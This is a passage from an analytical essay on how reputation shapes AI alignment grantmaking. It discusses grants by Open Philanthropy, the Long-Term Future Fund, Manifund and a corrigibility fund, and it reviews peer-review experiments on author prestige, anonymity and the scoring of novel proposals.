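Starting in 2019, a committee set the grant amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers, whom it calls "close-in people". Each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several large grantees, and each grantee received the average of the amounts proposed for it. Averaging scores led to the unusual plan's rejection in the earlier example of a five-person panel, but averaging sums of money is better for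 unusual work. If one of five members wants to give a group $10 million and the others want to give it nothing, the group gets $2 million. Under a majority vote, it would get nothing. Open Philanthropy said it chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment.

It acknowledged the committee's limits, saying it had struggled to understand these grantees well enough to hold them to account. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the grantees. It disbanded the committee in February 2022.

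Open Philanthropy published little reasoning for the committee's grants. In both 2019 and 2020, it said that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that the committee had set the amount. The grants had grown a great deal, while its stated view of the research had barely changed since 2017. But most of the increase kept pace with MIRI's spending. Open Philanthropy had aimed in 2017 to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant, together with the rest of the 2019 one, would cover roughly 60% for the next two years. The larger grants are therefore weaker evidence of entrenchment than they might seem, although they had also helped pay for MIRI's growth. When MIRI (2016) announced the first grant, it said the money would help it double its research team again.

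Project review alone would probably have given MIRI nothing in 2016, so its four grants, worth about $14.6 million in total, did protect unconventional work. Reputation was the main reason MIRI received funding in 2016, and a decision rule that favored enthusiasts helped it later. People still dispute whether the research deserved the money. MIRI has since moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication, while others have continued parts of the agenda. Kosoy, whose draft paper got a very mixed reception in the 2016 review, went on to develop infra-Bayesianism, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported through CORAL in 2025.

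### The April 2019 round

Open Philanthropy explained its funding of MIRI in unusual detail for a large grant. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) went further in April 2019. It recommended $923,150 in grants, and Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, wrote long explanations of many of them. He wanted to give his real reasons even when others were easier to defend, so the fund's critics had plenty of material to quote.

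Some of the reasons were personal. Another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended three people doing independent theoretical research on AI safety. One reason he gave for each was that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. One of the three, Anand Srinivasan, had co-founded a software company with Zhu. All three were insiders, but academic reviewers in machine learning would probably have rejected their plans. One plan drew on category theory and theoretical neuroscience to study how minds represent abstractions. The fund intended to have MIRI researchers assess the quality of the work.

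Readers objected to several grants. One commenter, trying to make the discussion less personal, suggested restating each complaint as a rule, such as "grantmakers should recuse themselves from granting to their friends," though the commenter didn't know which grant the original critic had in mind. Habryka agreed that the discussion should end in policies the fund could adopt. But he also wanted readers to feel free to share gut reactions, because people often notice a real problem before they can state it as a rule.

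After the August round later that year, another reader made nearly the opposite complaint. As far as this reader could tell, most of the independent AI safety researchers the fund had supported in the two rounds had little or no online presence. The reader would rather have funded people who wrote interesting things on LessWrong, and named five, including John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger.

The complaints suggest that the fund favored acquaintances more than forum writers. Favoring acquaintances is worse for outsiders, because anyone can read a LessWrong post and disagree with the manager who admired it, but only the manager heard the conversations that made Srinivasan seem promising. However, one of the five gave a simpler explanation for the missing forum writers, replying that they had hardly applied, apart from one application that the fund had declined in the previous round.

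In the same round, Habryka supported a researcher whose agenda he doubted. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, was working on "impact measures", which are meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought such work very unlikely to make much progress on the core of alignment, and knew other researchers who agreed. He recommended the grant because he admired how Turner went about the research, and asked readers not to take it as an endorsement of the direction.

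But Habryka also wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, if other researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about impact measures. So Turner needed people inside the alignment community who believed in his agenda, not just admiration for his method. The fund gave him another $30,000 in 2021 to work on a closely related problem.

Applicants didn't have to know the managers, either. One grant paid for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel popular in the community, as prizes at mathematics olympiads. Habryka didn't know the applicant, had received no strong endorsement of the team, and called this the weakest part of the case for the grant. It probably helped that the managers already liked what the applicant wanted to fund. Trust didn't guarantee money, either. Habryka described MIRI as one of the most competent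 teams in the field, but didn't recommend a large grant because he was unsure what more money would achieve.

A refusal from the same round shows how reputation can mislead a funder. The EA Hotel, in Blackpool, England, gave free board to people working on effective altruist projects. One of Habryka's several concerns was that its founders had been too eager for press coverage. Greg, who ran it, answered that The Economist had approached them while he was on holiday, that a reporter from The Times had turned up at the door, and that they had since refused about 20 requests. Habryka then said he thought his point was mostly false. Greg could correct the mistake only because Habryka had sent him the reasons for the decision, which funders seldom do.

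Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher on AI forecasting, has the longest documented history of the grantees in this round. Habryka initially recommended her because she had been part of the existential risk community for several years and he wanted her to have time to find a good role in it. He had read only a little of her work, and warned that he would read much more before supporting another grant for solo research. By 2021 a different manager, Daniel Eth, could assess what she had produced with two earlier grants. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report for that year, Eth praised her ambitious comparison of primate and bird brains and thought many academics would dismiss such work as too speculative. The fund gave her another $80,401. She earned this grant with work she had produced using money she got through her standing in the community. An equally able stranger might never have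 had the chance to produce that work.

### John Wentworth and "a sort of tenure"

In 2019, the reader wanted the LTFF to support Wentworth. The fund gave him $35,000 in its April 2021 payout. He worked alone and had published many articles on the AI Alignment Forum.

The grant was for testing the "natural abstraction hypothesis". People think in terms of trees, cars and other people, leaving out most of the physical detail. Wentworth's hypothesis is that such abstractions reflect the structure of the world, not just human habit. Very different learning systems would therefore tend to arrive at similar ones. If that is true, an AI system might already contain something close to the concepts people care about, which would make it easier to align. If it's false, a system could behave well in training while using concepts that stop matching human ones in new situations.

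Evan Hubinger, who had also been on the reader's 2019 list, wrote the fund's explanation. By then he worked at MIRI and was a guest manager at the fund. Hubinger found the plan very exciting, but said he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He wanted researchers who had already done good work to have "a sort of tenure", so they would feel free to pursue ideas that other people doubted. He was using the defenders' case for reputation-based funding to explain an actual grant, and he knew Wentworth's reasoning because he had read the posts.

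He also relied on references from Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both of MIRI, who were very positive about Wentworth's work. Hubinger considered MIRI researchers a good group to judge research of this kind. All three supporters he named therefore came from one small organization. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers had examined papers by Garrabrant and Demski and been largely unimpressed, yet a different funder now relied on the two as expert judges. They were the best people to ask if MIRI's researchers were right about their field, but if MIRI was wrong, Wentworth's references shared its mistake.

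An academic panel in machine learning might well have turned Wentworth down, although there is no sign that he applied to one. The fund's own managers would have approved the plan on its merits. Four of the six gave the grant the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one didn't score it. Averaging these scores would have funded him as easily as a champion rule. Wentworth didn't need tenure in 2021 because the managers already liked the project.

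Wentworth may have needed a reputation more for his later grants than for his first. At the end of 2021 the fund recommended a further $50,000 for six months of general research, not tied to a particular project. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explain in *December 2021* that they passed the grant to a private funder because such open-ended work might have gone beyond what a charity could pay for. SFF recommended $258,000 for him in 2025. By 2026 a new fund had left him out of its prizes because he was already well established. Alignment researchers still disagreed about his agenda some years after the first grant, when Adrià Garriga-Alonso expressed doubts about it to McLean. Wentworth's career shows that a funder's early confidence can last and spread to other funders, which could reflect either good judgment or entrenchment.

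Wentworth's standing also helped Aysajan Eziz, who received $45,000 from the fund for a nine-month apprenticeship with him. Habryka had little information about Eziz, but was excited about more people working with Wentworth. Hubinger had reasoned similarly about David Reber, who wanted $3,273 to build a demonstration of a theory by Michael Cohen. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project, but thought Cohen's record had earned him tenure and applied "the same reasoning" to Reber. Outsiders can therefore get funding through an insider's reputation, which helps those who can find a patron but also means that patrons decide, by their own taste, which newcomers get in.

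The same 2021 report describes a grant to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who wanted to study how altruism evolved in humans and what that might teach alignment researchers. None of the managers knew much about him, and he had little record in the field. Hubinger liked the proposal, thought it showed good research taste, and was reassured by a conversation and by having dealt with one of Carauleanu's collaborators. The fund gave him $2,491, about a fourteenth of Wentworth's grant. Hubinger said the small size of the request had lowered the standard it had to meet, though this wasn't a large factor. A fund that relied heavily on reputation thus backed an outsider after a kind of project review, but only for a very small sum.

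### AI Safety Camp, funded through doubts

AI Safety Camp brought newcomers together, first online and then in person, to try out research in small teams. Its plan was conventional, and a panel could easily have reviewed it. The case is relevant here because the grantmaker recommended the camp three times despite not knowing its organizers very well.

Before the first of these grants, in April 2019, Habryka had heard good things from past participants. He wasn't sure the camps had produced significant results, but suspected his uncertainty might be because he was less connected to people in Europe. He worried about conflict at long residential events, and about a weak camp becoming the center of alignment work in Europe. He said he would want to talk to the organizers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal.

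The fund renewed the camp's grant, though Habryka was less certain about it than about any other grant he recommended in that round. He had received little evidence about how the last two camps had gone, and admitted that his low expectations came from his view of such programs in general, since he hadn't looked closely at this one. Every participant in the second camp had produced something, which he took as a very good sign. But no alignment researcher seemed to have commented on any of it, perhaps because much of it was code that took a long time to read. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp another $85,000.

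The fund did not turn these organizers away for being on the edge of the network, as critics of reputation-based funding would expect. But the network did affect how well the fund could judge them. Habryka heard about the camp mainly from people he happened to meet, and noticed its output mainly when researchers he followed discussed it. He would have known much more about the same work if the camp had posted its results on LessWrong in an easily readable form.

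### PIBBSS and a donor who wanted it weirder

PIBBSS runs research fellowships for people from fields such as biology, physics and law who want to apply their knowledge to AI safety. The LTFF gave it $305,000 in 2021, when the program was new. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund based the decision mainly on the strength of the mentors who had agreed to take part. The managers worried that fellows with little background in effective altruism or AI safety would drift away afterward, but wanted to find out whether they would. Reputation helped outsiders in this case, because the fund's trust in the mentors led it to support fellows it had never heard of.

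In 2024, PIBBSS sought funding again. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training program, gave it $25,000 from his Manifund regranting budget. He explained in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that he thought its basic research had a low chance of success but might be critical if alignment turned out to be much harder than he expected. The main safety funders had moved toward applied work, so programs like PIBBSS needed other donors.

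Kidd said he didn't really know how to evaluate such speculative research and would rather defer to experts. He thought PIBBSS had that expertise, largely because of its people. He knew and greatly respected its operations director, Dušan Nešić, and had admired the vision of its former research director, Nora Ammann. He didn't know her successor, Lucas Teixeira, very well. Kidd's decision rested almost entirely on reputation, and as a regrantor he needed nobody's agreement. But the grant is a weak example of reputation protecting unconventional work, because PIBBSS already had a large budget and a track record, and Kidd said his money probably changed little. He gave the minimum the project had asked for, to leave time for other donors to consider it.

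Kidd worried mainly that PIBBSS was becoming too conventional. He thought it might be moving toward mainstream interpretability, perhaps because that would be easier to fund, and urged it to "embrace the weird". Ammann replied that after two years she hadn't been entirely happy with the program's research. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because nobody had connected them to anything testable, and she wanted roughly 10–15% of fellows to work on machine learning experiments. Teixeira said that new conceptual ideas remained the central focus.

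A patron can push researchers toward unusual work even when they have their own reasons to be more conventional. Such pressure is easy to overlook because people who worry about funders' influence usually expect it to favor conventional work. Kidd attached no conditions to the money, but a program that needed several donors like him might hesitate to add more experiments.

PIBBSS chooses its summer fellows quite differently from how Kidd chose PIBBSS. People who know the program, including alumni and mentors, read applicants' CVs and letters, assign trial work such as research proposals, and interview those who remain. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, asked Teixeira whether the program would admit someone like Darwin or Shannon, whose work didn't depend on quick tests against existing systems. Teixeira thought so. He added that a separate program for affiliates followed the staff's research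 tastes more closely, while the fellowship aimed for more variety and left the final decisions to mentors. Someone whose agenda the staff disliked would probably have a better chance with the fellowship.

### A specialist with a budget for one idea

Kidd deferred to other people because he couldn't judge the research. Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment work, solved the same problem by giving a specialist the money to distribute. In 2026 McCluskey talked at the LessOnline conference with Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI. Both were interested in "corrigibility". An AI system is corrigible if it helps the people in charge to notice its flaws, correct it and shut it down. McCluskey then paid for a fund devoted to the subject, which Harms manages without pay. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, hosts the fund and formally approves each grant.

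In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms argues that nearly all AI safety money goes to testing models, controlling them or studying their internals, and that very few people work directly on corrigibility. That makes the agenda neglected, but not necessarily heterodox. Harms notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who disagree about much else, both consider corrigibility central, and that the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave has a section on it. Most alignment researchers probably wouldn't call such work misguided, and may just prefer to do something else.

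The first round drew over 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million. Harms awarded $132,000 to eight individuals or teams, and Harms's *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) says how he came across most of them:

| Grantee | Grant | First contact or basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | $35,000 | Wrote to Harms in March after hearing him on a podcast |
| Ben Saudek | $3,000 | Wrote after the same podcast, then shared essays over the summer |
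| Florian Dietz | $20,000 | Harms had read and enjoyed his earlier paper |
| Rubi Hudson | $20,000 | Harms had missed Hudson's paper in 2025 but admired it later |
| Jared Glover | $20,000 | Sent a proposal; Harms invited him into a research group |
| Alfaxad Eyembe | $12,500 | Sent a proposal, then improved it after feedback |
| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | $20,000 | Sent a marginal proposal, then revised it |
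| Nick R. | $1,500 | Wrote in August and asked for feedback |

Kahn, Saudek and Dietz were insiders before they applied, and received 44% of the money. Glover, Eyembe, Wang and Liu, and Nick R. seem to have been outsiders, and their four grants made up 41%. Hudson is hard to classify. One can't say which group had better odds without knowing how many of each applied. Still, a palliative care doctor, a robotics entrepreneur and a recent philosophy graduate in Beijing all received grants from a fund run by one person from inside the community.

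Harms believes he can often learn more from who applicants are than from what they write, partly because he expected some applications to be dishonest and found many that were obviously written by AI. He also recognizes that judging applicants this way gives well-known people more than their share and makes the field insular. His ideal applicant was a relative outsider who had shown an interest in corrigibility before the fund existed. Most of the outsiders who succeeded had first become slightly known by writing early and responding well to criticism.

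The feedback also shaped the research. Harms thought Glover's first proposal looked like ordinary interpretability and control work, and the two refined it until it addressed corrigibility more directly. This may have improved the proposal, but it also means an outsider got the grant by moving toward the funder's agenda. Harms supported people whose views of corrigibility differ from his own, but he was unlikely to support theory too esoteric to interest people who make decisions about real systems, or work that couldn't apply to today's machine learning. The older agent foundations research that Open Philanthropy had supported might not have qualified.

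Some of these projects, such as building a benchmark or fine-tuning a model, look ordinary enough for academic reviewers to accept. McCluskey's decision to set money aside for corrigibility probably helped them more than any protection from hostile reviewers. Reputation mattered most at the first step, when a donor gave a budget to someone he knew and trusted.

A separate set of prizes went to finished work. In September 2026 Harms deliberately passed over Wentworth, Yudkowsky, Christiano and several others who had shaped the subject, preferring researchers who hadn't already "made it" (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, 2026). Few funders have published a rule that counts high standing against a researcher. But recent success still attracted more money. Hudson, who had just received a $20,000 grant, also won $14,000 for a paper that Harms had missed the year before. The grant projects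 are too new to judge, since Harms doesn't necessarily expect results before 2027.

### The people these cases leave out

Wentworth, MIRI and PIBBSS have documented histories because they got money, kept working and became known. A case history of an outsider whom every funder missed is much harder to write, since that person may have taken another job and left no record of their work.

The earlier model of an evaluator with no favorites shows how large this gap could be. Suppose 50 excellent insiders and 50 excellent outsiders apply to a funder. In the model, each insider has a 93% chance of a grant and each outsider has a 20% chance, so the funder supports about 46 insiders and 10 outsiders. A second funder judges outsiders as accurately as insiders and supports about 46 of each. Somebody who writes up the five most famous insiders will tell the same story about both funders: an unusual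 thinker, a perceptive grantmaker and a career that followed. The 36 outsiders whom only the second funder would have supported don't appear in that story, and adding more famous cases wouldn't reveal them.

Critics' examples have a similar flaw, because the overlooked people whom insiders can name are nearly always other insiders. The reader who in 2019 listed five people the LTFF should have funded had found them on LessWrong and, by their own account, knew the field mostly through public discussion online. The list couldn't include anyone who reasoned equally well in a notebook or in a journal the reader didn't follow.

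A grantee's later success is also a poor guide to whether the funder chose well, because the grant helps produce it. Funding let Wentworth publish more. A rejected applicant with the same ability would have published less, and someone comparing their records later would conclude that the funder had picked the better researcher.

The full dataset of applications proposed earlier would include people whom funders rejected, though not people who never applied. A small version is already possible because Harms named nine applicants whom he seriously considered but didn't fund in the first round. In 2029 somebody could compare their work with that of his eight grantees. Seventeen cases would be enough to detect only a very large difference, however, and other funders may have supported some of the nine by then.

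## Experiments on how reputation and novelty affect reviewers

Experimenters can test how an author's reputation affects reviewers by sending identical work to many reviewers and changing only what they know about the author. Comparing funded and rejected applicants can't show how reviewers would have treated the same work under another name. Researchers have run these experiments in finance, computer science and medicine, which have far more reviewers than alignment does.

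### One manuscript under three names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by two of its own authors: Vernon Smith, a winner of the Nobel memorial prize in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university with 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the finance paper, and 534 sent reports. The cleanest comparison involved 313 reviewers who agreed to review it without knowing who had written it. Each then received a copy with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

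| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Personal favors are an unlikely explanation, since few of the reviewers would have known Smith and he couldn't find out who they were. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person raises ratings of whatever they do. Some of the gap could still be reasonable, because a reviewer who can't check every step of an argument has some grounds for trusting an author with a strong record. But reviewers also gave Smith's copy better marks for its figures and tables, which they could see for themselves.

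Critics of reputation-based funding can interpret these numbers as evidence that Smith's name got the paper undeserved credit, while defenders can argue that reviewers underrated a good paper when they didn't see his name. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right because it has no independent measure of the paper's quality.

Inoua's disadvantage shrank when the invitation named him. The reviewers who still agreed to review the paper were milder, and their reports were not significantly more negative than those on the anonymous version. Smith's advantage remained, so the evidence that fame helps is stronger than the evidence that obscurity hurts. This was an extreme test, with one paper and a Nobel laureate, so its percentages should not be applied directly to an alignment fund.

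### Known authors at a conference

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) made a less extreme comparison in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, which studied 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names (single-blind review) and two who couldn't (double-blind review). They defined famous authors as those with at least 100 published papers, including three or more at earlier meetings of the conference, so a famous author was also something of an insider there.

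Tomkins and colleagues found that when reviewers saw the names, the odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, after adjusting for the blinded reviewers' scores. That would turn a 25% chance into 35%. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

These estimates may be too high. Scores from two blinded reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so they are a rough guide to its quality. If famous authors write better papers, reviewers who knew the authors' names may have noticed merits that the blinded scores missed, and the analysis would count this as an effect of fame. Reviewers also had some choice over which papers they got. But all reviewers received copies of the papers without names, which Tomkins and colleagues think may have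 weakened the effect.

Most of the other experiments also found that reviewers favor established authors. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which 119 reviewers assessed an invented orthopedics paper, and those who saw the names of two past presidents of the surgeons' academy were significantly more favorable. They also describe a trial with 1,498 economics papers, in which hiding names made no significant difference to authors at the best or the weakest institutions. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, found that single-blind review favored senior coauthors. But only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same with and without authors' names, and the study attributes part of that difference to noise.

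*Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) reports that hiding names can also make reviewers disagree more, and that it had a weaker effect on prestige bias than hoped. Names give reviewers a shared clue, so a panel that knows the applicants' names may agree more without being more accurate, like the twelve evaluators with a shared bias in the earlier model.

Authors' names affect which papers reviewers choose to review. At the web search conference, reviewers who saw names offered to review about 20 papers on average, compared with 25 for those who didn't, and they favored papers from top institutions. Among researchers who answered the finance journal's invitation, 39% agreed to review the paper when it carried Smith's name, 31% when it had no name and 29% when it carried Inoua's. Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) make a similar choice when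 they decide which applications to read closely.

*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that those where reviewers saw authors' names had fewer papers by newcomers to the conference. It adjusted for each conference's size, age and reputation, but conferences that hide names may differ in other ways.

### How reviewers score unusual proposals

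Defenders of reputation-based funding worry about how unusual plans fare even when reviewers don't know whose they are. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied this in a real grant competition at a US medical school, in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned each of 142 medical researchers 15 of the 150 anonymous proposals for research on hormone-related disease, and the researchers independently scored them from 1 to 10.

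To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian assign standard medical keywords to each proposal, then counted how many keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposal had a predicted score about 2.7 points below the least novel one. But a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random, but they couldn't randomize novelty, because nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing anything else about it. They estimated how novelty relates to scores from the 689 reviews of proposals from inside the university, where they could adjust for the applicant's publications and citations. They accept that highly novel proposals may be worse on average, so low scores alone don't show that reviewers underrate unusual work.

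Evaluators disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the others, which weakens the case for champion rules. If novel proposals typically drew one 9 and several 3s, as in the earlier five-reviewer example, their scores should have been more spread out. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) also argue in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging scores hurts novel ideas, but a champion rule would help only those with at least one enthusiastic reviewer.

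The random assignment gives firmer evidence about expertise. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than the most distant ones did, probably because they saw more of its flaws. Ranking the proposals by their closest experts' scores moved them by 32 places on average. The evaluators didn't know whose proposals they were reading, and personal ties may have a different effect on panels that see names.

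Reviewers of finished papers seem less hostile to novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found little connection between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in field as well as in what reviewers judged. Still, the finding fits the argument that funders who want unusual research should look at completed work, as they do when they rely on known reasoning.

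Novelty also differs from heterodoxy. An agenda that reviewers have known about and disliked for ten years is heterodox in their field but not new, so a count of unusual keyword pairs would miss it.

### What happens when evaluators see other scores

A reviewer who alone supports an unusual project may back down after learning what the others think. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two medical grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, and could then change their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores like their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45, on scales that ran to eight or nine points.

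Part of that difference arises because someone who gives a top score can't see a higher one. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen higher or lower ones, the simplest analysis gives a cut of 0.63 after seeing lower scores and a rise of 0.56 after seeing higher scores. Adjusting for the original score changes these to 0.66 and 0.50. Evaluators clearly respond to one another, but the extra weight they give to criticism may be modest.

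Small changes in scores can still decide who gets funded. Lane and colleagues separately analyzed the cases where the invented scores happened to match other reviewers' real scores. In those cases, evaluators were nearly three times as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and two in five of the proposals that would have won lost their place. Written comments suggest that evaluators who saw low scores went back to look for weaknesses. Lane and colleagues didn't measure how risky the proposals were, so the idea that sharing scores favors safe projects is their inference.

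A reviewer who gives a 9 when everyone else gives a 3 would still be far above the others after a cut of this size. A project with a milder supporter is more likely to lose that support. SFF could check whether this happens by comparing its evaluators' preferences before and after they discuss applicants.

### Removing names from grant applications

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, tested anonymous review after a 2011 study found that Black applicants won grants much less often than white applicants. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, used 1,200 past applications: 400 from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists matched to those applications, and 400 chosen at random from white scientists' applications. Contractors removed names, institutions and other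 identifying details, which took two to eight hours per application. Three new reviewers assessed each original, and three assessed each redacted version.

In the matched sets, white applicants scored 0.20 standard deviations better than Black applicants on the original applications and 0.10 better on the redacted versions. The gap narrowed because redaction worsened white applicants' scores, while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. But the planned test of whether redaction affected the two groups differently was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and the study was too small to detect a change of this size reliably.

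Redaction may have lowered white applicants' scores by removing a halo effect. But the applicants had written for reviewers who would know their identities, and the cuts may also have made some applications less persuasive. Redaction hid applicants' reputations too, but the NIH designed the study to look for racial bias, so it is only indirect evidence about insiders.

Redaction often failed to hide applicants' identities. Reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of reviews of redacted applications, and when they guessed, they were right 78% of the time. They identified 27% of the randomly chosen white applicants, compared with 19% in each of the matched groups. The random group had fewer early-career scientists and more people renewing a grant. Anonymity therefore probably fails most often for people with an established record, whose advantage it is meant to remove.

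*Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* found that when anonymity was optional, authors with more prestige were less likely to choose it. The study examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals, whose publisher began encouraging authors to hide their names partway through the study period. A reviewer who knows that prestigious authors tend to keep their names on may take a missing name as a sign that the author is unknown.

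### The Villum Experiment

Denmark's Villum Foundation has used anonymity since 2017 to attract unorthodox ideas in science and engineering. In its Villum Experiment program, the foundation judges only the idea, whereas in its other programs in the area it considers the person first, according to Aarhus University's *Unorthodox research ideas awarded DKK 15.1 million*. The foundation wanted scientists to submit their boldest ideas without fearing a reprimand from the peers who assess them.

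According to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of a 21-person international panel independently rate each anonymous proposal. Each panelist can also cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that gets one. Staff and advisers check applicants' CVs only after the panel has ranked the proposals. They can disqualify applicants at that stage, but the foundation's *Villum Experiment* page reports that they had never done so.

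This is close to pure project review, combined with a champion rule. A single reviewer can save a plan that the others dislike without knowing who wrote it, which suggests that a funder can protect unusual work without having to trust the person behind it. Anonymity can also let researchers known for one subject propose work on another without the panel wondering why.

Giving each reviewer one decisive vote protects unconventional work only to a limited extent. If one reviewer in ten likes an agenda, three reviewers chosen at random will include a supporter only 27% of the time, and that supporter may use their vote on something else.

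Despite its name, the Villum Experiment did not randomly assign proposals to anonymous or named review. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* points out that the program also introduced hidden names, independent scoring and the decisive vote together. Nobody can tell from the program's results which of these matters, and its applicants may differ from those who apply for ordinary grants.

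Grant recipients told the Villum Foundation that anonymity got their ideas taken seriously, and that they could never have tested them without the money. This is some evidence that the program funds work other funders would refuse, but it comes only from people the panel chose. Stage and Utoft (2022) likewise interviewed 24 recipients for *Starting grant with double-blinded review*. Hiding names hasn't removed every inequality, and *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) studied differences between men's and women's success in the program.

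Austria's 1000 Ideas program, which also seeks unconventional research, combines double-blind assessment with a partial lottery. Technopolis' *Evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews, which can't isolate the effect of anonymity. But the lottery would let researchers follow applicants who won or lost by chance. That would test the effect of early luck more cleanly than comparing narrow winners with narrow losers.

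### Which premises the experiments support

The experiments with papers partly support the critics' claim of entrenchment, since identical work got better reviews under a famous name. They don't show how much of that advantage would be unjustified for a grant, because a grantee has to carry out the plan and a good record is evidence that they can. The experiments also didn't follow anyone from one grant to the next, so they can't show whether an early advantage grows.

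The experiments give weaker support to the defenders' premise that reviewers underrate unconventional agendas. Reviewers gave very novel medical proposals low scores, but the proposals may have deserved them. None of these experiments tested whether evaluators judge a researcher's ability separately from the agenda. A funder could test this cheaply by asking evaluators to rate a researcher's ability from the same publication record and writing samples, paired with either a popular or an unpopular research plan.

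Even the better-supported results may transfer poorly to alignment. *The present and future of peer review* describes reviewers' biases as highly sensitive to context, and anonymity is harder to preserve in a small field. Huber and colleagues kept their manuscript off the internet until they had finished, but an alignment researcher with years of posts on LessWrong has a recognizable vocabulary and style. The NIH receives about 55,000 applications a year, according to Taffe (2021) in *Blinding peer review*, yet its reviewers still recognized about a fifth of the redacted ones. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* argues that masking fails because scientists work in narrow niches, where their data, study designs and self-citations give them away. Some alignment agendas have only a handful of people, and many alignment researchers would guess that an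 anonymous plan using infra-Bayesianism came from CORAL or someone close to it.

Anonymous review in alignment would therefore hide outsiders' identities better than insiders'. Evaluators who recognized the insiders' plans could infer that the rest came from strangers, so removing the names might change little. Reviewers from other fields would recognize fewer applicants but would also be more likely to think an alignment agenda is misguided. A funder who relied on them might need something like Villum's decisive vote to protect such an agenda.

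## Studies of person-based funding and reviewer ties in other sciences

The experiments covered single decisions, so they can't show how a grant affects a career, or whether reviewers who already know an applicant's work pick better projects. Economists and sociologists have studied both questions in the records of large funders, mostly in medicine. Nobody randomized those grants, so each study needs another way to separate the effects of money or connections from those of ability, since good scientists tend to have more of both.

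### What Hughes investigators did with their freedom

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and unanimously disliked the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant but urged him to drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

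Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce their question of whether scientists take more risks when a funder is more tolerant of failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, says it funds "people, not projects". It typically appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and keeps paying them for two years after letting them go. At the first review, which is lenient, about 16% of investigators lost their appointments, and how much they had published made no detectable difference. At the second review 28% did, and their output mattered a good deal.

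Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on the NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier record resembled that of a Hughes appointee, and dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group. They then measured how much each scientist's output changed after the appointment date.

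| Papers per scientist | Estimated effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the most cited 25% in the life sciences | +31% |
| Among the most cited 5% | +55% |
| Among the most cited 1% | +97% |

For the first three years the two groups performed about equally well. The Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five.

Azoulay and colleagues also found about 35% more "flops" among Hughes investigators, counting a flop whenever a scientist published a paper that did worse than anything they had published before the appointment. Much of that difference could be because Hughes investigators published more. The flop estimate comes from a simpler comparison between scientists, in which they published about 26% more papers overall. The near-doubling of top papers and the larger move away from old topics are much better evidence that they worked differently.

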